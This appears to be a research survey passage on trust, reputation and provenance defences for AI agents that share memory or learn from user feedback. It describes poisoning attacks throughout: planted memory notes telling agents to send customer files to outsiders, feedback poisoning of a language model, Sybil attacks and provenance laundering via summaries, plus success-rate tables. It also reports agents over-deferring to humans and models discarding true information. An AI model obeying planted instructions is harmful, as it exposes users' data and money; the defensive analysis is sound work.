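Several AI agents may write notes to one shared memory, so a bad note from any of them can mislead the rest. Some designers now give each agent a reputation. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory system that runs on the user's own computer and keeps a trust score for every agent connected to it. Each agent starts with a score of 1.0, and each signal about its behaviour changes the score as follows:

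new trust = old trust + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of earlier signals about that agent. The value of δ is +0.01 for a note consistent with the memory, −0.02 for a note that contradicts it and −0.03 for flagged content, so an agent loses trust faster than it gains it. The division makes each new signal count for less as the record grows. Once an agent's score drops below 0.3, the system blocks the agent from writing or deleting notes.

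Bhardwaj tested the idea on simulated agents, using a different formula and a starting score of 0.667. After 200 operations each, honest agents averaged about 0.95, and an agent that had poisoned the memory from the start scored 0.05. The system blocked no honest agents. But the simulation did not include facts that change over time, and the penalty for contradictions could do harm when they do. For example, an agent that correctly reports a colleague's new address loses trust because it contradicts the old note.

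Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, extend reputation beyond a single computer. In their system, Cairn, agents from different organisations rate the tools, websites and other agents they have used, and can look up the ratings before using something new. Let a be the total weight of good ratings and b the total weight of bad ones. Then:

average = (1 + a) / (2 + a + b)

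confidence = (a + b) / (a + b + 3)

score = confidence × average + (1 − confidence) × 0.5

A source with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0. One rating of the worst kind lowers the score only to 0.46, so a single malicious rater has little effect on it. Ratings also lose half their weight every three days, so a source needs new good ratings to keep a high score. A tool with ten perfect ratings today would score 0.82, but without new ratings it would fall to 0.72 after three days and 0.52 after twelve.

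A reputation should measure reliability rather than popularity. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge three comments by each of 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The quality of an agent's comments had almost no correlation with its "karma", the site's own score. Agents with poor comments had a median karma of 117, and those with good comments had a median of 116. Most of the poor comments were lazy or self-promoting rather than malicious. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but a careful person might have judged the comments differently.

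### Newcomers have no record

Every contributor starts without a record, so the designer has to decide how far to trust newcomers. If they get full trust, an attacker who has ruined one account's record can open another account. If they get none, the system learns nothing from them, and they may never be able to earn a record. This could seriously reduce adaptability, since the first person to cross a new bridge may well be a visitor who has never used the app.

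Many designers give a source with no record a middle value. In *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents that share memory, an agent with no record counts as 0.5. Its reputation rises by 0.015 when it gets a task right and falls by 0.020 when it gets one wrong, so it must get more than 57% of tasks right for its reputation to rise over time. The program also replaces a stored reputation of exactly 0 with 0.5, which gives an agent with the worst possible record the same trust as a newcomer. This is easy to fix, but it shows why a system should store "unknown" separately from "average" or "bad", as Cairn does with its confidence figure.

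Chard and colleagues found that a strict filter can prevent a system from learning whom to trust. In their simulation, agents chose other agents to do tasks and then rated them, and some agents always gave wrong answers. The researchers measured how well the ratings identified these unreliable agents with an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged agents that were unreliable with the share of unreliable agents flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The F1 score was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose better-rated partners more often but not exclusively. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2.

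The strict rule failed because low-rated agents received no more tasks, and so no more ratings. The system could then no longer distinguish a liar from an honest agent that had made an early mistake, though the liars did not necessarily do much damage, since few agents were using them. Newcomers had a similar problem, because in this simulation an agent needed at least two full ratings to reach a confidence of 0.2 and could not get any until another agent used it.

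A system can put newcomers on probation by accepting a little of what they send, checking it and increasing their influence as their record grows. The 0.94 result suggests that a system can favour proven sources and still collect enough evidence about the others. The record can also be short. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) reports that a method that asked each user to label 20 messages needed five times as many as the Meta method, which implies that the Meta method needed about four per user.

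Even four may be more than most people supply. Only 31% of BlenderBot 3's users rated any reply, so a filter based on ratings would have had no record for the other 69% and a short one for many of the rest. Probation works best for services with regular contributors, such as a company's own agents, and worst for public websites that people visit once.

### Good records that go bad

An attacker can behave well until the system trusts it and then start to deceive. Bhardwaj simulated an agent that wrote normally for 100 operations before it began adding contradictory notes. Its trust score fell from 0.90 to 0.25, below the threshold for blocking. The result is encouraging, but any false notes the agent wrote before its score crossed that threshold could have entered the memory.

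Under the published formula, an agent that starts with a trust score of 1.0 and writes only contradictory notes would drop below 0.3 after about 42 of them. If it first collects 100 good signals and its trust can't rise above 1.0, it could plant twice as many false notes, about 84, before dropping that low. The count would be higher if the system missed some of the contradictions.

One remedy is to let old evidence count for less over time. In the simulation by Chard and colleagues, agents that answered correctly at first and then turned bad were caught in 95% of cases within the time allowed, and the rest were caught in longer runs. But bad records also expired, so a detected agent gradually returned to the pool, and others had to be harmed by it again before its score fell. Another remedy is to undo the damage. SuperLocalMemory stores each note's author and later changes, so its user can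 find everything a discredited agent wrote.

Some sources are reliable on most subjects and unreliable on one. Ghasemi and Crowley give the example of an evaluator who is honest about arithmetic but agrees with whatever the user believes about politics. A single trust score averages reliability across subjects, so it may look accurate overall while the system goes wrong on the questions where the source is biased.

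Their solution is to learn a separate level of trust for each kind of situation, using occasional audits in which the system obtains the true answer from outside. In their experiments, this worked even when 80% of the evaluators were adversarial. The audits are essential. The method guarantees a limit on losses, and the part of that limit that depends on audits is proportional to 1/√p, where p is the share of cases audited, so auditing 1% of cases instead of 4% doubles that part. Auditing an arithmetic answer takes almost no effort, but it may be impossible to get a true answer to a disputed political question.

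### Forged origins and extra accounts

A trust score is useless if the system credits an item to the wrong source. The "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example, submitted their requests through the user's own account, so a filter based on records would have treated those requests as input from the most trusted person available. An honest agent can also copy a false claim from a web page into shared memory, where the filter would trust it because of the agent's good record.

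In *Forget to Improve*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters if a note's origin is forged. Their system, CURATOR, manages the notes of agents that run on small devices and share what they learn. It scores each note by its estimated usefulness minus its estimated harm, rather than scoring agents by their past behaviour. The harm estimate depends partly on whether the note came from the agent itself, another agent or an outside source, and on how closely it resembles an instruction.

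Without protection, attacks using four poisoned notes succeeded 75% of the time. With CURATOR, none succeeded, even with fifteen poisoned notes. When the attackers disguised fifteen notes as the agent's own, 30% of attacks succeeded. The disguise only partly restored the attack, probably because the filter still checked for wording that resembled instructions. As in SafetyMix, information about the source worked best when combined with a check of the content.

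Digital signatures make identities harder to forge, so a system can confirm who sent something. But as Chard and colleagues point out, knowing who runs a service is different from knowing how well it performs. Signatures also don't show where a trusted sender copied material from, so the system has to record the original source as well as the last sender.

An attacker can also control many accounts at once, known as a Sybil attack. The accounts can praise one another and give honest users bad ratings. When Chard and colleagues simulated agents that gave everyone else the lowest possible rating, honest agents kept their good reputations as long as the attackers were a clear minority. When attackers made up close to half of the agents, the system classified nearly all the honest ones as bad.

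Ilagan makes the same criticism of the Meta filter, that it could fail if coordinated trolls outnumbered the helpers. Ilagan's own method has several users label each message and looks for patterns in who agrees with whom, so it can learn from consistent trolls by reversing their labels. It doesn't require most users to be honest, but it does assume that most messages are safe.

The best defence may be to make a good record hard to earn. If an account has to supply 100 sound items before it counts, an attacker with 1,000 accounts needs 100,000 sound items. Writing that many would once have taken a great deal of human work, but a language model can now do it cheaply. The same requirement would exclude nearly all casual users, who have no reason to contribute 100 times. Making a record harder to earn therefore works best where sound contributions need something that software can't easily produce,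 such as a confirmed purchase or a phone that has actually crossed the bridge it reports on.

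## The case for admitting everything and limiting its influence

When a system rejects an item and keeps no copy, it can't use that item later. Suppose the navigation app discards the first report of the new bridge. When a second driver reports the bridge, the app has no record of the first report, so it discards the second too, and this can continue indefinitely. If it had kept the first report and given it a little influence, the second could have added to it. Supporters of this view want a self-learning system to admit strange and unpopular input but limit how much that input can change it until more evidence arrives.

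In the training formula, this means setting cᵢ between 0 and 1 and revising it over time. The system then doesn't have to treat an item that scores just above a threshold completely differently from one just below it.

The limit has to apply to a contributor's total influence, not just to each item, because an attacker whose items each count for a tenth can send ten times as many. If the total is limited to 5, five items count in full, but 200 items count for only 0.025 each. Per-user removal is the extreme case, in which a distrusted user's limit is 0.

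### A small trusted set and a large untrusted one

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) gives the best theoretical support for this view. It examines what a system can learn when most of its data may be bad. In the paper's semi-verified model, the system receives n items. An unknown share α of them is sound, meaning drawn from the distribution the system is supposed to learn. The rest can be anything, including items from an attacker who has seen all the sound ones. The system also receives a much smaller number of items that are verified to be sound.

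The reasoning is that bad data must either resemble the good data and bias the answer only a little, or differ from them, so that the system can separate the two. Suppose the app is estimating how long it takes to cross the bridge, and 300 honest drivers report about 6 minutes. Attackers who report 7 minutes can't move the estimate by more than a minute. If they report 40 minutes, their reports form a separate group.

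When honest drivers are in the minority, the app can't identify the honest group from the reports alone. But it can narrow the possibilities to a short list, such as 6 minutes and 40 minutes, and one verified trip is enough to choose between them. Charikar and colleagues show that the number of verified items needed grows only logarithmically with the list's length.

Their main guarantee concerns the average loss on sound data. Let F(w) be that loss for a model w, and let w* be the best possible model. From the untrusted data alone, their algorithm finds a small region of possible models, at least one of which satisfies:

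F(w) − F(w*) ≤ constant × S × r / √α

Here S measures how much the sound items disagree about which way to adjust the model, and r is the size of the range of models under consideration. The limit holds whatever the attacker sends, but it doubles if the share of sound data falls from 64% to 16%. Verified items help choose a model from the region, and in some settings one verified item is enough to find a good model with high probability.

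The algorithm reduces the influence of suspicious items gradually:

1. Give each item its own copy of the model, and fit each copy to its item while keeping all the copies close together.
2. For each item, find the average of many copies (at least αn/2 of them) that fits the item best. Let zᵢ be how much worse this average fits than the item's own copy.
3. Multiply the item's influence by (zmax − zᵢ) / zmax, where zmax is the largest gap for any item that still has influence.
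4. Repeat until the copies lie close enough together.

An item that many others support has a small gap. If three items have gaps of 8, 2 and 0, the first loses all its influence, the second keeps 75% and the third keeps all of it. Charikar and colleagues prove that the sound items together keep at least half of their original influence, a limit on false rejection that few filters can offer.

The guarantee assumes that the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), which rules out neural networks. It also assumes that the sound items are numerous and fairly consistent with one another. A designer has to estimate α and S because the algorithm uses both in its settings.

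Even when these conditions hold, the limit can be too loose to be useful. Charikar and colleagues give the example of a program that separates two classes with a straight boundary, as a simple spam filter does. For that program, the limit is no better than the loss of one that always gives each class a 50% chance.

The most troublesome assumption for a self-learning system is that all the sound data come from one fixed distribution. After a real change, the first accurate reports no longer fit that distribution, so the algorithm may treat them like an attacker's. Verified items collected before the change would then help the system choose the old answer, so the trusted set also has to be updated as the world changes.

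The "bad" data may also be answers from other groups of people that are not wrong. *A Data Prism* (2017), a follow-up on cases where sound data are a small minority, discusses using such methods to extract information about one demographic group from a large mixed data set. The verified items then determine which group's answers the system learns.

### Weighting whole sources

A more practical method gives each source a weight according to how closely its data match a small trusted set. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, choose the weights vᵢ, which must add up to 1, by minimising:

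sum of (vᵢ × dᵢ) + λ × √(sum of vᵢ² / mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the number of items from source i. The discrepancy dᵢ is the largest difference, across all allowed models, between a model's loss on that source and its loss on the trusted set. The first part of the formula favours sources that resemble the trusted set, and the second favours using as much data as possible. Every item counts equally if λ is very large, but only the most similar source counts if λ is close to 0. The researchers chose λ by testing different values on the trusted data.

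They tried the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products, where a program had to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. For each product, the program had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. It misclassified 31.2% of reviews when it treated all this data alike, 30.1% when it used only the trusted reviews, and 28.9% when it used the weights. The improvement is small, but it shows that outside data can help even when treating it the same as trusted data does harm.

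A second test used pictures of animals from 59 sources. When 50 were corrupted, for instance by blurring pictures or shuffling labels, the weighted method did clearly better than the trusted set alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and clearly worse in none. This partly answers the doubt Koh and colleagues raised about small trusted sets, since 500 trusted pictures were enough to identify the sources worth using, but few enough that outside data still helped. However, nobody had designed the corruption to get past the weighting.

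### Raters who are reliably wrong

A rater who always prefers the worse of two answers gives as much information as one who always prefers the better, if the system knows which rater is which. Removing the hostile rater discards that information. Signed trust uses it by allowing a rater's trust to be negative.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use signed trust to train simulated robots from comparisons. A rater looks at two attempts at a task and chooses the better one, and the system learns a reward R, which is a score for each attempt. If rater k has trust tₖ, the probability that this rater prefers attempt A to attempt B is:

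P = 1 / (1 + e^(−tₖ × [R(A) − R(B)]))

Suppose A scores 2 points more than B. A rater with trust 1 prefers A 88% of the time, a rater with trust 0 prefers it 50% of the time, and a rater with trust −1 prefers it 12% of the time. So when a rater with trust −1 chooses B, the system counts the choice as evidence for A.

The system learns the rewards and the trust values together. At the start, all attempts score the same and all raters have equal trust, so the first adjustments follow the majority. Trust then rises for raters who agree with the rewards learned so far, falls towards 0 for those who answer at random, and becomes negative for those who consistently disagree.

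In the main tests, three simulated raters were reliable and one was hostile. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into place, the robot trained with signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusts all raters equally stayed close to 0%. Another method, designed to filter out unreliable comparisons but not to handle a rater who is systematically wrong, achieved about half the success rate of signed trust.

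A hostile rater was sometimes more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the researchers combined two reliable raters, two random ones, and a fifth that was either hostile or random. The robot's score averaged 533 with the hostile rater and 263 with a third random one. Each average covers only five runs, and the hostile rater's advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

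The method needs reliable raters to outnumber hostile ones. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities, so no one can tell from the ratings which version is right. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one hostile one, the method found the right version every time. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it never did, and it inverted the reliable rater's judgements. A few verified comparisons might identify the right version, as they do in the semi-verified model, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest work on outside checks of this kind.

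An attacker can also avoid inversion by being inconsistent. When the hostile rater reversed only some judgements, its trust value ended up near 0 or slightly above. Such random lies do little harm, but the method gives each rater only one trust value, so it could miss someone who lies about a single subject.

Per-user removal would ignore honest people with unusual views, but signed trust could do worse by counting their votes in favour of what they oppose. Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting votes is appropriate only when all raters share the same underlying goal. Raters may share one when judging whether a robot opened a door, but they often don't when judging whether a joke is offensive.

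### Trust that falls and recovers

Some systems have neither a trusted set nor any record of who sent what. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose that such a system should judge feedback by its effect on the learning process. They argue that refusing items outright risks "irreversible information loss from early misjudgments", so their system only reduces the influence of doubtful feedback, using a factor cᵢ that they call experience trust.

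To calculate an experience's trust, the system tracks how much its own behaviour changes between updates, whether it keeps preferring the same action in the same situation, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. It sorts experiences into a stable cluster and an unstable one, and trust is the probability that an experience belongs to the stable cluster. In the tests, the system recalculated trust every 1,000 steps.

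The researchers tested the idea on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that learns from a reward after each step. During the middle 40% of training, they replaced 30% of the rewards with random numbers. Average trust fell, levelled off well above zero, and gradually recovered once the rewards were accurate again. In another experiment, they reversed every reward for the first 30% of training, and trust again recovered afterwards. When they added noise that was large but unbiased, trust settled at a moderate level, which suggests the system can distinguish noisy feedback from misleading feedback.

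The effect on performance varied. With 30% of rewards corrupted, the average score rose from 805 to 854, a gain smaller than the typical difference between runs. The worst score improved more, from 383 to 634. When corruption occurred only in certain situations, the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914. These results come from a handful of runs on simple simulated tasks.

The designer still has to decide how cautious the system should be. Zhang and colleagues found that if the system updated trust too often, it reacted to chance fluctuations, and if it updated too rarely, it was slow to detect changes in the feedback. A slower system is less likely to be misled by a brief run of bad feedback, but it also takes longer to trust feedback that has improved.

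Restoring trust in later feedback does not necessarily undo what the system learned earlier. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier for 20,000 steps and deliberately swapped some labels during the first 6,000. Its accuracy later recovered to about 98%, but its uncertainty fell while the labels were swapped and stayed low. They interpret the low uncertainty as lasting damage. The evidence is thin, because classifiers usually become more certain as they train anyway.

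Zhang and colleagues do not claim their method would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Such an attacker could try to send lies that the system learns smoothly, which would leave little trace in the monitored signals.

### Lessons that wait for evidence

An agent can also store a lesson immediately but wait before using it widely. LiSA, a system developed at Google and Seoul National University (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, *LiSA*, 2026), applies this approach to guardrails, which are programs that decide whether to allow an agent's next action. The guardrail's model stays fixed. When users report a wrong decision, a larger model turns the reports into general lessons, such as that sharing public information is acceptable even for professionals in confidential roles.

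Each lesson has a count of supporting evidence (s) and a count of contradictions (c). LiSA calculates its confidence as:

confidence = the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution

The Beta distribution describes how reliable the lesson might be, given the evidence so far. The lesson's confidence is the 5th percentile of this distribution. This is a cautious estimate because, under the model's assumptions, there is only a 5% chance that the true reliability is lower. If nothing contradicts the lesson, its confidence is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), which gives 0.22 for one supporting report, 0.549 for four and 0.61 for five. The guardrail uses a lesson only when its confidence is at least 0.55, so a lesson needs five supporting reports if nothing contradicts it, or about seven if there is one contradiction. Weaker lessons stay in storage and can still be used if later evidence raises their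 confidence enough.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three collections of cases about privacy and harmful requests. In each simulation, the guardrail handled 50 or 60 cases a day for five or ten days and received a correction only when it made a mistake. To imitate unreliable users, the researchers reversed a share of the corrections at random. Performance is an F1 score averaged over the two possible decisions:

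| Method | No false reports | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Reuse of similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General lessons, used at once | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When 20% of reports were false, LiSA kept about 69% of the improvement it made with accurate reports. The method that used general lessons immediately kept about 33%, because a single false report could become a rule that affected many later decisions.

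Further tests suggest that the confidence requirement was responsible for much of LiSA's advantage. With 20% false reports, LiSA's score fell to 0.854 when the researchers removed the requirement. It was 0.883 when they used a lesson's simple success rate, s / (s + c), which is 1 after a single supporting report. When all reports were accurate, removing the requirement made almost no difference (0.959 against 0.962), so waiting for evidence did very little harm. But the standards for right and wrong decisions did not change during the simulation. Waiting would probably do more harm in a workplace that had just changed its rules, because the guardrail would keep making the same mistakes until enough reports arrived.

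LiSA's confidence requirement is also weaker than it sounds. When LiSA creates a lesson from a day's reports, it counts every report that recommends the same decision as support, even if the report is about something else. So five unrelated reports that all recommend refusal could bring a new lesson into use immediately. LiSA also stores narrower rules for situations where similar cases have had different answers, and it applies these without any confidence requirement. A single false report could create such a rule if its case resembles a correctly reported one.

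The false reports in these tests were independent of one another. An attacker would send several that agree, and the formula counts reports regardless of whether they came from different people. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong.

### Can one person's ratings change a model?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the honest majority will outweigh a few hostile users if developers collect ratings from enough people, as many developers have assumed. The paper simulates a user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. This user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it produces the false one. The developer later trains the model on these ratings together with everyone else's.

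The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The researchers tested the model with multiple-choice questions that did not include the attacker's instructions. It chose a false claim about an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had included the relevant question in the original prompts. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

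Adding more honest ratings did not help much. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do little to push it back.

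If this explanation is right, the share of sound ratings about the same claim matters, and their share of the whole training set is largely irrelevant. Thousands of people may rate a chatbot's recipes and cover letters, but if only one person rates its answers about an invented animal, that person supplies all the evidence about it. The semi-verified model does not solve this problem, because its guarantee would have to apply to each claim separately, and the developer would need a verified item about an animal that nobody else has heard of.

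The attack was much less effective when the model had to write its own answers. The model still produced insecure code in 60% of its answers to programming questions, but it did not repeat the invented facts or the false news in its own words, even with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained the false content. The researchers also tried DPO, another common way of training on ratings, and reported an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They describe this as comparable to their main results, but it is far smaller.

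The study shows that ordinary ratings can change what a small model treats as true, but not that a member of the public can do this to a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues did not attack one, and they point out that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. A company might limit how many ratings it accepts from each person, remove near-identical prompts, or ignore ratings of answers that the user had dictated. Zephyr-7B is also far smaller than the models that leading companies offer today, and the experiment does not show whether larger models are easier or harder to influence.

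### Limiting influence properly

Supporters of weighting can reply that this experiment did not test their proposal. Every rating counted in full, including 200 attributed to one person. If each contributor's total weight were capped at 5, those 200 ratings would together influence the model about as much as five ordinary ones. That would probably weaken the attack greatly, although someone would have to test whether many low-weight ratings in the same direction have the same effect as a few full-weight ones.

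An attacker could get around such a limit by opening many accounts (a Sybil attack). Twenty accounts limited to the influence of 5 full ratings each could together have the influence of 100, which was enough to have an effect in the study. The limit therefore works only as well as the developer can detect accounts that belong to the same person.

A developer could also borrow LiSA's idea and hold back any claim until several independent contributors have supported it. This would stop an attacker with only one account, but it would also hold back the report from the first driver to cross the new bridge. That report would at least stay in storage for the next driver to confirm, but some facts will only ever have one witness.

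Limiting influence is hardest for agent memory. Training can count an example at a fortieth of its normal strength, but a language model reads the whole of any note it retrieves. Software can use provenance to retrieve doubtful notes less often, but a single retrieval can be enough to cause harm. If a note tells the agent to forward a customer's files to a stranger, the agent exposes those files the first time it obeys.

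## The case for storing outside information but restricting its use

An email announcing a supplier's new bank account can read the same whether the supplier or a thief wrote it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe attacks that exploit this by planting a false statement that contains no instruction and nothing unusual for a detector to find.

Supporters of restricted use want the agent to remember what the e-mail claimed and where the claim came from, but to take no consequential action on it, such as paying money, changing settings or sending out data, until someone confirms it. The agent could put the new account number in a draft payment sheet straight away, but it couldn't send money there yet. If the claim was unusual but true, the user would have to answer a question to confirm it, whereas a strict screen would have discarded it.

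Restricting how an agent uses stored information makes its safety depend less on judging text, which language models do badly when the text looks ordinary. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had models score stored notes from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and tried different thresholds for blocking them. A threshold that allowed every legitimate action also let 26% of attacks succeed. Getting the attack success rate below 5% meant blocking two-thirds of legitimate actions.

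### From a supplier's e-mail to a payment

Designs differ in their details, but most would handle a new account number from a supplier called Northgate roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the e-mail and proposes a note with the number. The runtime, meaning the ordinary software that surrounds the model and carries out its requests, stores the note with the label "untrusted" and the e-mail as its source. It bases the label on the channel through which the text arrived, so an e-mail gains nothing by including the words "verified by your bank".
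2. Some weeks later, the agent condenses its notes. The summary keeps the label and the source.
3. The user asks the agent to pay Northgate's invoice. The agent proposes a payment to the new account. Because the number comes from an untrusted note, the runtime holds the payment and shows the user the number and its source.
4. The user phones Northgate to check, then approves. The payment goes through, and the runtime stores the number as the user's own statement, so the next payment needs no prompt.

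The second step needs a rule for summaries that draw on several sources. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, apply one to each claim in a summary:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among the sources that support it

One approach ranks sources by authority, from lowest to highest: unknown sources, external text, trusted tools, the user's history, values the user has confirmed, and the system itself. External text is enough for looking something up, but a purchase or password change needs a value the user has confirmed. The rule applies to each claim separately, so a user's remark about a company's delivery times doesn't give any authority to an account number in the same summary.

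Designers disagree about how much a single confirmation should permit. In Louck's system, it covers one action with one value and one amount, and the agent can't reuse it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent reuse a confirmed value with the same tool indefinitely. This reduces prompts, but the agent could pay the right account for the wrong invoice without asking. Jiang and colleagues also stress that "trusted" means authorised, not necessarily true. A value that was true when the user confirmed it can also go out of date, a problem that *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes for stored memories in general.

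PerMIT also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. That model receives only a placeholder until someone confirms the text, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't change its plans. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted notes.

### How agents lose track of their sources

Labels have to survive summarising because agents often store outside text in their own words. Louck gives the example of a web page that tells agents to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. An agent reads the page and writes a note about it. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what appears to be its own advice and follows it. Louck calls this laundering, and describes three ways in which it can happen:

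- The agent summarises outside text, and the summary looks like the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool returns text that an attacker controls, so the text appears to come from the tool.
- An attacker plants the same claim in several places, and the copies appear to confirm one another.

When systems summarise conversations into memory, they often record outside claims as if they had the user's authority. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Memory Becomes Authority* with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it, and in the other it came from a source that could not speak for the user, such as an outside report. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven language models, and 48 of the 49 combinations stored at least some of the unauthorised claims as if they had the user's authority.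 The other combination stored none of those claims at all.

On average, the systems upgraded 18% of the unauthorised claims, a lower rate than "48 of 49" might suggest. They dropped 74% and stored only 8% with their limits intact. But the upgraded claims were dangerous. When Zhan and colleagues gave agents notes with no trace of the source, the agents took the forbidden action in 50% of cases and the permitted action in 49%, so they were not distinguishing between the two.

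This can happen without an attacker. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into short stored facts. In every test, both took a tentative remark that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted and stored it as a flat statement that she had administrator access. A store that kept the original wording never did this. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an agent's notes about changing permissions end up granting rights that nobody gave.

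Kwon also tested adding the word "unverified" to the stored fact. With mem0, agents wrongly granted access in 72% of cases without the tag and, depending on the model, in 28% to 52% with it. Telling agents not to trust the memory stopped the wrong decisions, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When agents could check the memory against a staff directory, all three models in that test made every decision correctly. However, the directory was always accurate, and real ones may not be.

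### Binding authority to origin

Louck's solution is to make a note's authority depend on where its content originally came from, however the agent later rewords it. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to note x, and let τ be any of the three laundering methods, applied once or repeatedly. The defence is non-malleable if, for every note and every such change:

D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

A defence that checks wording fails this test because a summary is worded differently from the original. One that follows recorded links between notes can also fail, because the agent may drop the link when it writes the summary.

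In Louck's system, TMA-NM, anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted. This includes the output of a trusted tool if the agent gave the tool untrusted input. An untrusted value can support a consequential action only if the user approves that particular action or at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value. The company's supplier register and the bank would count as independent, but ten copies of the same web page would not.

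Louck used a computer to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model of the system, with three notes and up to two sessions, and found none in which an untrusted note could cause an action without proper approval. A partly hand-written argument extends this result to larger systems. In tests on eight language models, laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time both with no defence and against a filter that scored content, 47% of the time against a filter that followed links between notes, and never against TMA-NM.

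Louck reports that TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that the undefended agent could take, but this result covers only actions that trusted sources had confirmed. When a legitimate action depended on unconfirmed outside information, as the first payment to Northgate's new account would, TMA-NM always asked the user. Louck calls this the correct behaviour, but it still interrupts the user, and the study did not measure how often that would happen in real use.

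The protection also depends on honest sources and correct labels. When attackers controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source stopped these attacks, but the system then has to ask the user more questions, because few facts have three independent sources.

### Labels and enforcement in six models

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, November 2026) measured how much protection comes from the labels and how much from the runtime's enforcement. It simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant dealing with 20 invented companies. The user directly stated 20 details, such as which account a company wanted its payments sent to. Another 15 true details appeared only in outside documents.

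Outside documents also contained 30 planted items. Ten were instructions to take an extra action, such as copying files to an outside address, ten contradicted something the user had said, and ten supplied a detail the user had never given. Each item came up again in a request 1 to 40 sessions later. Five runs gave 150 items per model.

Motwani compared three conditions:

- With no defence, notes had no recorded source.
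- With visible labels, the model could see whether each note was trusted and where it came from, but nothing stopped it from ignoring this.
- With enforcement, the runtime also blocked actions based on untrusted notes until the user confirmed the value.

A simulated user approved every correct value and one in ten planted ones. The table shows the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action:

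| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Most of the variation in the first column came from what the models saved. Llama saved something from every planted document. The other five saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded documents, which contained phrases such as "Ignore the earlier setting", but from 132 of 250 plainly worded ones. These models were good at spotting suspicious orders but much worse at spotting ordinary-looking lies, the weakness that restricted use is meant to address. Their caution also kept out true information. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents.

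Visible labels worked better for some models than for others. When only an untrusted note was available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it in 566 cases, but Terra did in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349. When a trusted and an untrusted note were both available, all six models always chose the trusted one if they used either.

Zhan and colleagues found similar results with seven models. Correct labels reduced unauthorised actions from 50% to 6% on average, but one model, GPT-5.4 mini, still took them in 33% of cases. A developer who relies on visible labels therefore has to test each new model before switching to it. Such testing matters less with enforcement, which in Motwani's test failed only on Llama, and only when the simulated user approved a planted value.

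### The cost when nobody attacks

Motwani repeated the simulation without the planted items to see what the defence cost in ordinary use. The next table shows the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user:

| Model | No defence | Visible labels | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% |
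| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
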